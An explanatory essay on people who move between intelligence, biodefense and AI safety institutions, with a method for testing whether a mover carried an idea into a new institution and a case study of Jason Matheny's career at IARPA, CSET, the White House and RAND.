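# Career moves between intelligence, biodefense and AI safety institutions, and what they carried

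## The institutions, and how people move between them

Intelligence agencies, biodefense offices and AI safety organizations in the United States and Britain hire from one another. Since about 2009, a small number of people have worked in at least two of three fields: intelligence or national security, biosecurity or biodefense, and AI safety. *Biosecurity* means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge. *Biodefense* is government work to detect, deter and respond to a biological attack. *AI safety* is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. A move between two of the three fields is a *crossover*, and the person who makes it is a *mover*.

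The fields share a particular worry that an AI model could enable someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Judging that risk takes knowledge of pathogens and AI models, and often a security clearance. Few people have all three, so the institutions borrow people from each other.

### Government bodies

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research that US intelligence agencies might one day use. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose job notices describe the research as "high-risk/high-payoff". The program managers who run this research each develop a new idea, set the goals and the tests for judging it, and handle the contracts and money from start to finish, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*. When ODNI advertised for an office director, it explained that candidates have to argue for a new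 research program during the interview process, so IARPA hires people partly for an idea they already have.

IARPA's staff is small enough that AI and biology can fall to the same program manager. An archived 2020 roster, *Our Program Managers*, has fifteen names. Jeff Alstott's entry lists artificial intelligence, technology forecasting and biology. Kristen Jordan's lists biosurveillance (watching for outbreaks) and technologies to defeat weapons of mass destruction. David Markowitz, whose fields were computational neuroscience and machine learning, ran FELIX, a program to detect genetically engineered organisms.

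Congress established the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. OSTP says it advises the president on the scientific aspects of national security, health and other subjects, and helps review research budgets each year. The National Security Council (NSC) dates from 1947 and is formally a meeting of the president with senior cabinet members. A staff that coordinates policy among departments does most of its daily work. Federal law caps the policy staff at 200, according to the Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*.

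The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Sixteen are federally funded research and development centers, where the government pays for the work and a contractor employs the scientists. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces the model to the Second World War and to a belief, still common, that federal hiring and pay rules drive technical talent away. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons. They also have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical and biological weapons, so Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* names them as possible sites for classified tests of AI models. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors a separate biodefense laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. By Gallo's figures, it spent about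 $50 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, compared with $3.9 billion at Los Alamos.

The AI safety institutes, the newest of these bodies, are government teams that test advanced AI models. Neither of the two main ones is a regulator. Britain announced its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it three jobs: testing models, doing basic safety research, and passing information among governments, companies and academics. The department argued that only governments can test for national security dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Its first list of things to test for included the help that models could give with biological and chemical science.

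Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI", in line with a wider change in federal vocabulary that Terrill (2026) described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center is also supposed to work with the Energy Department, OSTP and the intelligence agencies, so its staff deal with most of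 the other government bodies described here.

### Nonprofits, think tanks and companies

Three nonprofits recur in the careers that follow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began with nuclear weapons and now has a large biological program. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studies epidemics and biological threats and advises governments on them. SecureBio, in Boston, is the most technical of the three. It works on detecting unknown pathogens early, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and testing AI models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

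RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are think tanks. CSET, at Georgetown University, studies AI and other new technologies for a national security audience. RAND is much older and larger, and it works for the government under contract. Gallo lists four federally funded centers that RAND runs, three for the military and one for Homeland Security, which together had about $235 million in federal research spending in fiscal 2024.

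The leading AI companies employ people trained in biology to find out what a new model can do in their subject and to design safeguards that stop it from helping with a weapon. They have to weigh the risk of misuse against the harm of hindering legitimate research. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives an example of each concern. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's researchers determined that their models were close to the company's "high" threshold in biology, and the company invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss biological defense. A year later, Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after scientists complained that they were too strict.

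Some of the testing comes from outside the companies. SecureBio says developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests in their safety documents, though it calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. A company can adopt a biosecurity test without hiring anyone from biosecurity, so these citations don't by themselves show that people moved between the fields.

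### The routes

IARPA's program managers serve fixed terms, typically three to five years, though ODNI has advertised both three-year posts extendable by up to two years and two-year posts extendable by one. The stated purpose is a steady supply of new people and ideas. IARPA's *Our People* puts the number of managers so far at more than 100. All of them had to expect to leave, so a former manager's move to the White House or a think tank needs no special explanation. The alumni and directors whom IARPA singles out went mostly to defense research and industry, among them a director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office and a chief innovation officer at a Raytheon business. The exception who matters most for AI is Jason Matheny, who went from program manager to IARPA director, then to the White House and then to the presidency of RAND. IARPA's selection is not a random sample, but it suggests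 that moves into AI safety are a small part of the agency's turnover.

People who move by political appointment get the most authority and the least job security. Senior NSC staff tend to be political appointees. A senior director can chair the meetings where departments work out policy options, but the job can end abruptly. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, took the NSC's senior post for biosecurity and pandemic response in early 2025 and resigned in July. Think Global Health reported that his departure left no senior White House official responsible for the subject.

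Below that level, agencies lend officials to one another, an arrangement called a detail in the United States and a secondment in Britain. The official keeps the old job and returns to it. Julia Curlee was acting senior director for intelligence programs at the NSC until the White House removed Curlee in April 2025. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) writes that detailees serve one or two years, bring their agency's knowledge into the White House and give the agency a channel back. Curlee also writes that learning an NSC job takes 12 to 18 months. If that is right, detailees on one-year tours leave about when they become useful, which limits how much any one of them can change.

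The route depends on the host wanting staff on loan. By Curlee's account, the White House told 160 career detailees to clear their desks on January 22, 2025, and by June the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, down from 186 at the end of the Biden administration. Curlee has an obvious stake in the story, but former officials described a similar decline in biosecurity staffing to the Post. They said a White House team of as many as 30 had shrunk until, at times, nobody worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA staffers with little background in the field. The Atlantic Council, in *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, cautions that not every reorganization is a decline and sees some sense in moving pandemic preparedness into the NSC. It still accepts that too few people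 remained, though it takes its staffing numbers from the Post.

An *IPA assignment*, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, is the usual way for a university or nonprofit employee to work inside a federal agency without giving up the outside job. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the person to have held a career position with the home institution for at least 90 days, and everyone involved to sign a written agreement. The assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must go back for at least 12 months before taking another. The assignment ends if the home job ends.

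The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explains how these assignments work in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignee either receives a temporary federal appointment or comes on detail while remaining an employee of the home institution. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so a nonprofit can pay for a person who works full-time in a federal office. Assignees can lead projects and assign work, but they cannot rate, reward or discipline federal employees. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them, including the ban on taking part in matters in which their home organization has a financial interest. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs and not to use the program for career changes.

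Each IPA agreement has to state how the assignee will use the new knowledge and skills afterwards, so assignees are expected to take knowledge home as well as bring it in. State, local and tribal governments, universities, certain nonprofits and the federally funded centers are eligible, but ordinary companies are not. A RAND analyst or a Sandia scientist can therefore go to the White House on an IPA assignment and return, while an employee of an AI company has to get there another way, usually by resigning.

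Fellowships are a looser way to move between institutions. The nonprofit Horizon places people with technical and policy backgrounds in federal offices, and in June 2026 it launched a fellowship to do this quickly for AI security. Fellows gain access and experience, but their authority depends on the office. The junior White House fellow without a clearance could not have read much of the relevant intelligence.

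Consultants and board members can carry influence between fields without changing employer, so a search of job changes alone would miss them. Consultants often advise several clients at once, and a client may ignore the advice. Board members vote on strategy and on who runs the organization, but they meet only a few times a year and seldom see the daily work through which a testing method or a publication rule becomes established.

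### Biosecurity's own circulation

Biosecurity people were moving between government and nonprofits well before AI companies wanted them. Beth Cameron ran the NSC's office for global health security and biodefense at the end of the Obama administration. By the time the first Trump administration dissolved that office in 2018, Cameron was at NTI, building its biological program. When Joe Biden took office, the White House asked Cameron to come back and rebuild the office. Two NTI leaders announced the move in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, praising Cameron's work on pandemic preparedness and on reducing biological risk without mentioning AI. Moniz had also come to NTI from government, where he was Obama's energy secretary and had charge of the national laboratories.

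Jake Jordan left NTI for consulting and later returned. Jordan was a senior director on NTI's biological team from 2018 to 2020, then advised program managers and directors at DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder, and ARPA-H, its health counterpart. Jordan also supported Operation Warp Speed, the federal push for a coronavirus vaccine, and went on to lead a $400 million portfolio of scientific and consulting contracts. NTI then hired Jordan back as vice president for its biological program, the post Cameron had left. This time AI was part of the case for the appointment. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary, spoke of "accelerating advances at the intersection of AI and the life sciences".

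The two announcements also show how hard it is to credit a person with a change. Moniz and Rohlfing counted NTI's Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative among the successes of the program that Cameron built. NTI later said that Jordan had launched and led the same initiative. Both accounts can be true, since Cameron headed the program and Jordan worked in it, but someone who read only one announcement would have credited only Cameron or only Jordan.

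Because people were already moving between institutions in this way, a move into AI does not by itself show that someone planned to bring anything along. Someone who has already gone from a nonprofit to the White House and back may join an AI company simply as the next move in the same career. Such people may still have changed the places they joined, and there are two hypotheses about how.

One hypothesis is that movers brought *biosecurity norms* into AI, such as graded containment (stricter precautions for more dangerous agents), review of research that could be used for harm as well as good, and withholding hazardous detail from publication. The other is that movers brought an *AI-risk framing* into national security, which treats advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe that calls for testing and limits, as well as a tool and a field of competition with other countries. Both may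 be true, even of one person at different points in a career. But if the institutions were already changing and hired people who suited the change, neither hypothesis is right.

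## When a job move carries an idea, and how to tell

Suppose a biologist leaves a biosecurity nonprofit for an AI company. Ten months later, the company announces that two outside reviewers must read any result about dangerous pathogens before the company publishes it, a rule the nonprofit has had for years. The biologist may have brought the rule along, but the company could also have adopted it after the hire without the biologist making any difference.

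### What carrying means

A mover *carries* a practice or way of seeing a problem when they cause the new institution to adopt it at a time when it otherwise would not have. A mover who argues for a rule and loses has not carried it. Suppose a biologist joins a company and helps draft a review rule, which the company adopts. If pressure from regulators would have produced the same rule three years later, the biologist still carried it, since three extra years of review are a real difference. But if the company would have adopted the rule that same year anyway, the biologist did not carry it, however much of it they drafted.

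A person who changes jobs can also carry just part of a practice. Perhaps the company had already decided to have some kind of review, and the biologist added the idea that the reviewers should come from outside. A claim that someone carried an idea has to be that specific, especially when many people drafted the document, as they did the 2023 executive order on AI.

Four other things can look the same from outside.

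*Selection* means hiring someone because the institution already wants what that person believes or knows. In January the company decides to have outsiders review its biology papers, advertises for somebody who has run such a review, and hires the biologist in March. The biologist writes the rule, but any of the other finalists would have written much the same one. IARPA is a mixed case because it makes candidates argue for a new research program at interview. The agency wants new ideas, but it may not have had a candidate's particular idea before the interview.

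A *common cause* is a third factor, such as a funder or a shared community, that explains both the move and the change. For example, a philanthropist who funds the nonprofit's work might also own a stake in the company, recommend the biologist for the job and press the board for publication review. The company would then have adopted the rule even without the biologist.

Institutions can also borrow ideas by analogy, without anyone changing jobs. Someone at an AI company might read how virology laboratories handle hazardous results and copy the procedure. Something similar may have happened when Anthropic named its AI safety levels after laboratory biosafety levels.

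Sometimes the mover changes to fit the new employer. The biologist arrives with no view on publication, adopts the company's, and within two years defends it so fluently that outsiders assume it came from biosecurity. Nobody seems to know how common this is. Chalmers, Klingler‐Vidra and colleagues (2022), in *In and out of revolving doors in European Union financial regulatory authorities*, point out that worries about people who go back and forth between regulators and banks rest mainly on assumptions about how each side socializes them. Yet most scholars study people entering such jobs, sometimes people leaving, and almost never both.

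Some people keep their beliefs even when their employer's interests conflict with them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gives the example of corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs. Haas also asks whether officials' interests come from their posts or from beliefs they brought with them, which they would be likely to pursue even after leaving. This suggests that if the biologist still argues for outside review at the next job, where nobody expects it, the belief probably wasn't just part of the company's culture.

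### Five conditions

Five conditions help to separate carrying from these lookalikes. The failures below are all variations on the biologist's case.

1. The mover held the idea before the move. *A failure:* the biologist's earlier papers are all about vaccine storage, and the first mention of publication review comes in a talk six months into the new job. The biologist may have learned the idea from the company.
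2. The new institution lacked the idea. *A failure:* an internal policy from the year before the hire already requires outside reviewers, and the new rule only gives the old policy a name.
3. The mover had the position to introduce it. *A failure:* the biologist tests models in a laboratory, while publication belongs to a legal team in another city that never consults the laboratory.
4. The timing fits. *A failure:* the company announces the rule ten months after the hire, but the legal team had circulated a finished draft two months before the biologist's first day.
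5. A document or witness links the person to the change. *A failure:* everything else is in order, but there are no drafts or minutes, and no colleague remembers who proposed the rule.

A case can meet all five conditions and still be selection. The company that made up its mind in January had no rule before the hire, and the biologist believed in outside review, had the authority to set it up, did so on a plausible schedule and signed the memo. Evidence from before the hire, such as the job advertisement or a budget line for reviewers' fees, can show what the company already intended. Checking for common causes takes the same kind of research. The conditions therefore identify good candidates, but somebody still has to check each rival explanation.

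### Research on experts who change jobs

Haas was writing about *epistemic communities* rather than individual movers. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with those problems. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem ask them for advice and delegate work to them. Members then take posts in government and international bodies, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. The process depends on people, because ideas "would be sterile without carriers".

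This is a fair description of how biosecurity experts might come to matter in AI. But an epistemic community can also be a common cause of both the hire and the policy change. If its members advise the company from outside, write the reports its staff read and fill its vacancies, the company may well change because of the community, whichever member it hires. Haas recommends testing for influence by comparing organizations where the community was active with others where it was not, and by looking at policy before, during and after. For the biologist, the comparison would be a rival company that hired nobody from biosecurity. If the rival adopted the same rule in the same month, the claim that the biologist carried it is weaker. Such comparisons may be scarce. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most work after Haas dealt narrowly with groups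 of scientists and with single cases.

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) can explain a good deal of resemblance between organizations without crediting any individual. It describes three processes that make organizations in the same field more alike, even as the people in charge try to change them. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organization depends on, such as a government or a funder. Mimetic change is copying, typically by organizations unsure what to do. Normative change works through the professions, as people with the same training and contacts fill similar posts and apply the same standards. Only normative change requires people to move, and even then the particular person may not matter, because the profession could have supplied another with the same views.

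Better evidence that individual hires can move knowledge comes from engineers. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to firms in other countries. Patents cite earlier patents, which leaves a public record linking one firm's ideas to another's. Using regressions, the researchers found that a move was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less bound to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business.

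A biologist at a young AI company fits that description well. An AI-risk specialist who joins an old intelligence agency, whose methods have been settled for decades, fits it less well. If the pattern holds outside engineering, biosecurity norms should have entered AI companies more easily than AI-risk framing entered national security. That assumption is very uncertain, because someone drafting a safety policy has no duty to credit anybody, whereas an American patent applicant is legally required to disclose relevant earlier work.

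In the computer model in *When do firms learn by hiring*, Pham and co-authors found that firms whose practices fit together closely had more trouble absorbing what a new hire knew, because existing staff kept pulling the organization back to its old ways. Struggling firms in complex environments may also learn less when they hire aggressively, since the newcomers give conflicting advice. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* adds that embedded habits can sometimes make new knowledge easier to absorb. Simulation results depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than the patents. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a company with ten biosecurity hires absorbed ten times as much biosecurity knowledge as a company with one.

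Knowledge can also flow back to the institution someone left. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the hiring firms' patents. The biologist's old nonprofit may likewise learn about AI from the company, perhaps just because former colleagues keep talking. Carrying, as defined here, concerns only the new institution, so this return flow is a separate effect. The rules for IPA assignments are meant to encourage it.

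The closest precedent for these careers comes from bank regulation. *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance* (Seabrooke and Tsingou, 2021) traces careers between 1971 and 2011 in two groups that worked on financial stability. The first was a policy elite of 37 people who helped make Basel II, the 2004 international standards for bank supervision, and the second was 140 staff from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) program for assessing national financial systems. The study uses archives, LinkedIn and public biographies to code each year of each career as academia, policymaking or financial markets. In the Basel group, 24 of the 37 had crossed between these fields, and the group averaged 1.54 crossings a person, compared with 0.75 for the IMF staff.

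Basel II gave large banks considerable freedom to assess their own risks with their own models. Seabrooke and Tsingou see this as *intellectual capture*, in which people who had worked in both banking and regulation came to share a view of sensible regulation and no longer saw other options. One official told them that people follow the mandate of whichever institution employs them, but their thinking changes very little. At the IMF, by contrast, Seabrooke and Tsingou concluded that the organization's mandate mattered more than its staff's earlier careers.

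The career data are impressive, but I doubt they can bear much causal weight alone.

The interviews support the causal claim better than the counts do. The 37 leave out many national regulators who spoke only for their own country, so 24 in 37 is not the rate among everyone who worked on Basel II. The proposals also first took shape in a report by the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior financiers, officials and academics, whose members could trade ideas without changing jobs. Selection affects the IMF data too. Staff with more than three missions to advanced economies averaged 1.13 crossings, but departments picked people for missions partly for their knowledge of the financial system concerned.

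Roger Ferguson, a member of the Basel group, worked with banks as a lawyer, went to the consultancy McKinsey, joined the Federal Reserve's board in 1997 and left for the reinsurer Swiss Re in 2006. Seabrooke and Tsingou treat him as someone who reproduced the markets' approach to financial stability inside policymaking. His career shows that he had the opportunity to carry that approach with him. To show that he did, a researcher would still want a statement of the approach from before 1997, and a draft or a colleague connecting him to a particular provision.

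### Hoop tests and smoking guns

*Process tracing* tests a causal claim about one case by asking which documents and dates one should find if the claim is true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the tests by whether failing one rules out the claim and whether passing it is enough to confirm the claim.

A claim must pass a *hoop test* to stay under consideration, but passing doesn't prove it. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports the claim, while failing weakens it only somewhat, since many guilty people are never caught holding the gun.

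Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies of a blow to the head. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium, using curried mutton to hide the taste, and only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night. The curry is therefore smoking-gun evidence that the plot began in the household, and the theory that a stranger called Simpson did it fails a hoop test.

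A claim that an idea was carried must meet all of the first four conditions. It fails if, for example, the legal team finished its draft before the biologist arrived, even if a testimonial credits the biologist. Evidence linking the person to the change could confirm the claim, but its absence doesn't refute it. Company and government records are often closed, so many claims will remain unproven, and they shouldn't be reported as false.

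The more unusual a link is, the more it proves. The dead trainer had a surgical knife with him. Collier notes that the knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it is extraordinary, but only a "straw in the wind", a clue that offers weak support, if it is a bit odd. The same applies to wording in policy documents. If the company's rule repeats a peculiar phrase from a paper the biologist wrote years earlier, that is strong evidence, but a shared term like "dual-use research" is weak evidence because the whole field uses it.

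Rival explanations can both be true, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum. Selection might explain why the company wanted a review rule, and carrying might explain why the reviewers come from outside.

### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the named tests altogether, on the ground that pieces of evidence differ in how strongly they confirm a claim, not in type. They ask how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if a specific rival is true. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the claim had beforehand. For a claim M, a rival R and two pieces of evidence:

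$$\frac{P(M\mid E_1E_2)}{P(R\mid E_1E_2)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid M)}{P(E_1\mid R)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,M)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,R)}$$

The last fraction is conditioned on E₁, so the weight of the second piece of evidence depends on how surprising it would be to someone who already had the first.

The numbers in this example are made up and describe no real person. Let M be the claim that the biologist brought the outside-review rule to the company, and R the claim that the company had already decided on the rule and hired the biologist to write it up. Assume that one of the two is true. M starts with a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

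A trade newsletter then credits the biologist with the idea. Newsletters tend to credit individuals even when a committee did the work, so the chance of such an article is perhaps 60% if M is true and 20% if R is. Because the article is three times as likely under M, the odds of M rise from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Next, a former manager says in an interview that the company had no plans for outside review until the biologist proposed it. Suppose this statement is ten times as likely under M as under R. The odds then rise to 10:1, or about 91%.

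Suppose the manager knows the story only from the newsletter article. The manager is then equally likely to repeat it whichever claim is true, so the interview has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%. If the manager read the article but also sat in one of the relevant meetings, the ratio might be 2 instead of 10. If the manager was instead the newsletter's only source, the article adds nothing to the interview, which on its own raises the odds from 1 to 3 up to 10 to 3.

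| How the article and the interview are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The manager was the newsletter's only source | 10 | 10 to 3 | 77% |
| The manager relied partly on the article | 6 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The manager only repeated the article | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Fairfield and Charman give a similar example, in which an informant tells a researcher in December a story that a newspaper had printed in May. They also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a source said something, and asking how likely that source would be to say it under each explanation. By this test, an employer's announcement praising a new hire is weak evidence. Employers praise new hires whether or not the hires go on to change anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

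The result also depends on the starting probability. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, starting at 10% gives 77% and starting at 50% gives 97%. The evidence behind the 91% figure is well short of what Fairfield and Charman would call "decisive". They suggest reserving that word for a likelihood ratio of around 1,000, and the ratio here is at most 30.

They acknowledge that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary. Other methodologists have questioned how to implement the approach and whether it is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* is a reply to them. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic is useful even to people who leave the numbers out. That seems the sensible way to use it for real careers. A precise probability that a particular official changed a particular policy would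 be mostly invented, but a researcher can always ask whether two witnesses got their story from the same source.

### Naming people

Evidence about a named person should come only from public professional records, such as official biographies, publications, testimony, speeches and on-the-record interviews. Haas recommends much the same sources for identifying what experts believe. A person's employer or funder doesn't count as evidence of a belief. People work at biosecurity nonprofits whose publication policies they disagree with, and a researcher can take a grant from a philanthropist who worries about AI without sharing that worry.

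Saying that someone carried an idea requires evidence that they held it before the move, and a previous employer is not enough. Treating it as enough would be unfair to the people concerned, and almost every mover would pass the test automatically. The drawback is that ideas from the intelligence agencies will be the hardest to trace to a person, because an intelligence officer's earlier work may be classified, while biologists and AI researchers have usually published theirs.

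## From existential-risk research to IARPA, the White House and RAND

Jason Matheny is the person most likely to have carried an AI-risk framing into national security. He was writing about human extinction before he joined IARPA. He then directed the agency, founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the White House and became president of RAND. Jeff Alstott and Ben Buchanan worked at some of the same institutions.

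### What Matheny believed before 2009

Matheny trained in epidemiology and expected to spend his career in international health. In 2002 he was in India, working on malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, when scientists synthesized a virus from scratch for the first time. He called this an "oh, crap" moment in Nesta's *How tech will change our lives*, an interview from about 2023, because public health now had to deal with artificial diseases as well as natural ones. He moved into biosecurity, and over the next few years began to worry about emerging technologies more generally.

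Matheny's publications fit his own account of his career. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, a biography from his doctoral years, lists papers on incentives for developing biodefense drugs and vaccines and on what an influenza pandemic would cost American hospitals. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* on Congress's website, his employers before IARPA included Oxford University and the Center for Biosecurity, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

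Matheny stated his views most clearly in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, a 2007 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He argued that even if extinction this century is very unlikely, preventing it could be worth a great deal, because it would save all future human lives. The value of a preventive measure is the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of all those lives. Their value is so large that even a tiny reduction in probability can justify substantial spending. As an example, he calculated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against large asteroids.

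Biology was more prominent a year later. Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008), in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction*, put the chance of any one natural hazard killing off humanity at less than one in 100 million a year and thought human technology was more dangerous. They worried particularly about engineered pathogens and recommended safeguards on gene-synthesis equipment and faster disease surveillance. AI barely appears, and the closest remark is that advances in neuroscience and computation might improve cognition and so speed up the invention of weapons.

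*How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* warned that pathogens copy themselves, so a "small arsenal" can become exponentially destructive. Matheny made the same point about small arsenals around 2017, when he was directing IARPA, in The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, and again to Nesta as head of RAND. Since he kept this belief through several changes of employer, he is unlikely to have picked it up from one of them.

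The first condition for carrying an idea is having held it before the move. He meets this condition easily for catastrophic biology and fairly well for catastrophe in general, but there is little evidence from before 2009 that he meets it for AI in particular.

His main posts since then are easier to date:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | IARPA, starting as a program manager |
| 2015–2018 | Director of IARPA |
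| 2019–2021 | Founding director of CSET |
| March 2021–June 2022 | Three concurrent White House posts |
| July 2022 onward | President and chief executive of RAND |
| 2023, until December | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

He was still RAND's president in April 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him announcing new members of its board.

### What he began at IARPA and what he inherited

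IARPA was a few years old when Matheny arrived, and it had taken its methods from DARPA. Research teams competed on the same measures, and the agency stopped funding the ones that fell behind. Managers had to answer the Heilmeier questions, a DARPA checklist that asks what a project is for, what is new in it, what it will cost and how to tell whether it worked.

The forecasting tournaments are more likely to have started with him. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he said he became interested after reading Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which tested forecasts of world events over 20 years and found that many were hardly better than chance. IARPA asked teams to forecast real events and scored their forecasts afterward, so that crowds and algorithms could compete on the same questions.

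Matheny used a simple model to explain why crowds forecast well. In the model, each person's judgment is the truth plus random error and systematic bias. Averaging many judgments cancels much of the random error, and also some of the bias if the forecasters rely on different information and reasoning. IARPA got even better results by averaging a fairly large group of people with good records, but picking the single best forecaster worked badly.

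One tournament ran for four years and collected about 3 million forecasts from around 40,000 people, according to Matheny in *IARPA Reaching Out to Nontraditional Industry* (2018). Corrin (2015) quoted him in *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* as saying that many of the agency's programs were organized as tournaments. About two years later, he said tournaments made up maybe a quarter of its research.

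This case meets the five conditions fairly well. The 2008 essay called for more research on technology forecasting, so Matheny had at least the general idea before he arrived. He also had the position, and the timing was right. The main rival explanation is selection, but Matheny told Statecraft that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, and two other senior officials protected the research even though they weren't completely convinced the methods would work. Superiors who already wanted tournaments would probably have had fewer doubts. However, nearly all of this testimony comes from Matheny himself.

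The practice didn't last in the form Matheny wanted. Thousands of intelligence analysts used IARPA's crowdsourcing tools between about 2009 and 2019, but by 2023 he knew of no similar activity in the US agencies. British intelligence had a system called Cosmic Bazaar, which he said IARPA's work had prompted. He attributed the US lapse to managers not being very motivated to keep such a system going without a protected budget and support from the top. The best-documented thing he carried into intelligence is a way of scoring predictions, rather than a biosecurity norm or a way of framing AI risk.

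#### Biology and AI

IARPA also spent more on biosecurity under Matheny. Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2016, reported that the agency's biggest recent increase in investment was in biosecurity. Matheny told The Cipher Brief at about the same time that the country was about five years behind where it needed to be. He may have driven the increase, since a director can move money and he had wanted better biological defenses for a decade. But gene editing had also become much cheaper and easier by then, and another director might well have done the same.

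It is hard to say who began the individual programs. The IARPA roster that lists David Markowitz as FELIX's manager shows only who was running each program in December 2020, more than two years after Matheny left. It also lists Paul Kolb as the manager of Fun GCAT, which developed ways to tell whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. Kolb specialized in antenna design, electromagnetic simulation and optical imaging, so he had presumably taken the program over from somebody else.

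According to Eaves, the three defense technologies that worried Matheny most were AI, biotechnology and cybertechnology. Matheny told The Cipher Brief that autonomous systems and biology were among the technologies whose capabilities people "only vaguely understand". His concern about AI was a clear change from 2008. He spent most of the years in between in the intelligence community and could have learned to worry about AI there, but he could equally have learned it from friends at Oxford or from watching machine learning improve.

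The most direct sign of an AI-risk framing in government from this period is the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the White House released in 2016 and which Matheny co-led, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. One of the plan's seven strategies covered safety and security, and the plan called for research on long-term safety, including the safety of systems that might rewrite their own software. That concern would have been familiar to existential-risk researchers at Oxford. But officials from many agencies produced the plan, and AI safety was already a subject of public debate by 2016, so crediting Matheny with that passage would require a draft or a colleague's account.

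#### The question about regret

Matheny also changed what IARPA asked before it funded research. The Heilmeier list has a general question about risk but nothing specific on theft or misuse. He told Statecraft that IARPA added questions such as these:

- How long would a major rival take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources take?
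- Would we regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the program?
- Can we build defenses before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?

Managers also had to suggest red teams, which try to defeat a technology by thinking like an enemy. Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that someone would steal a secret technology. He said people who work behind guards and locked doors tend to overestimate how secure they are.

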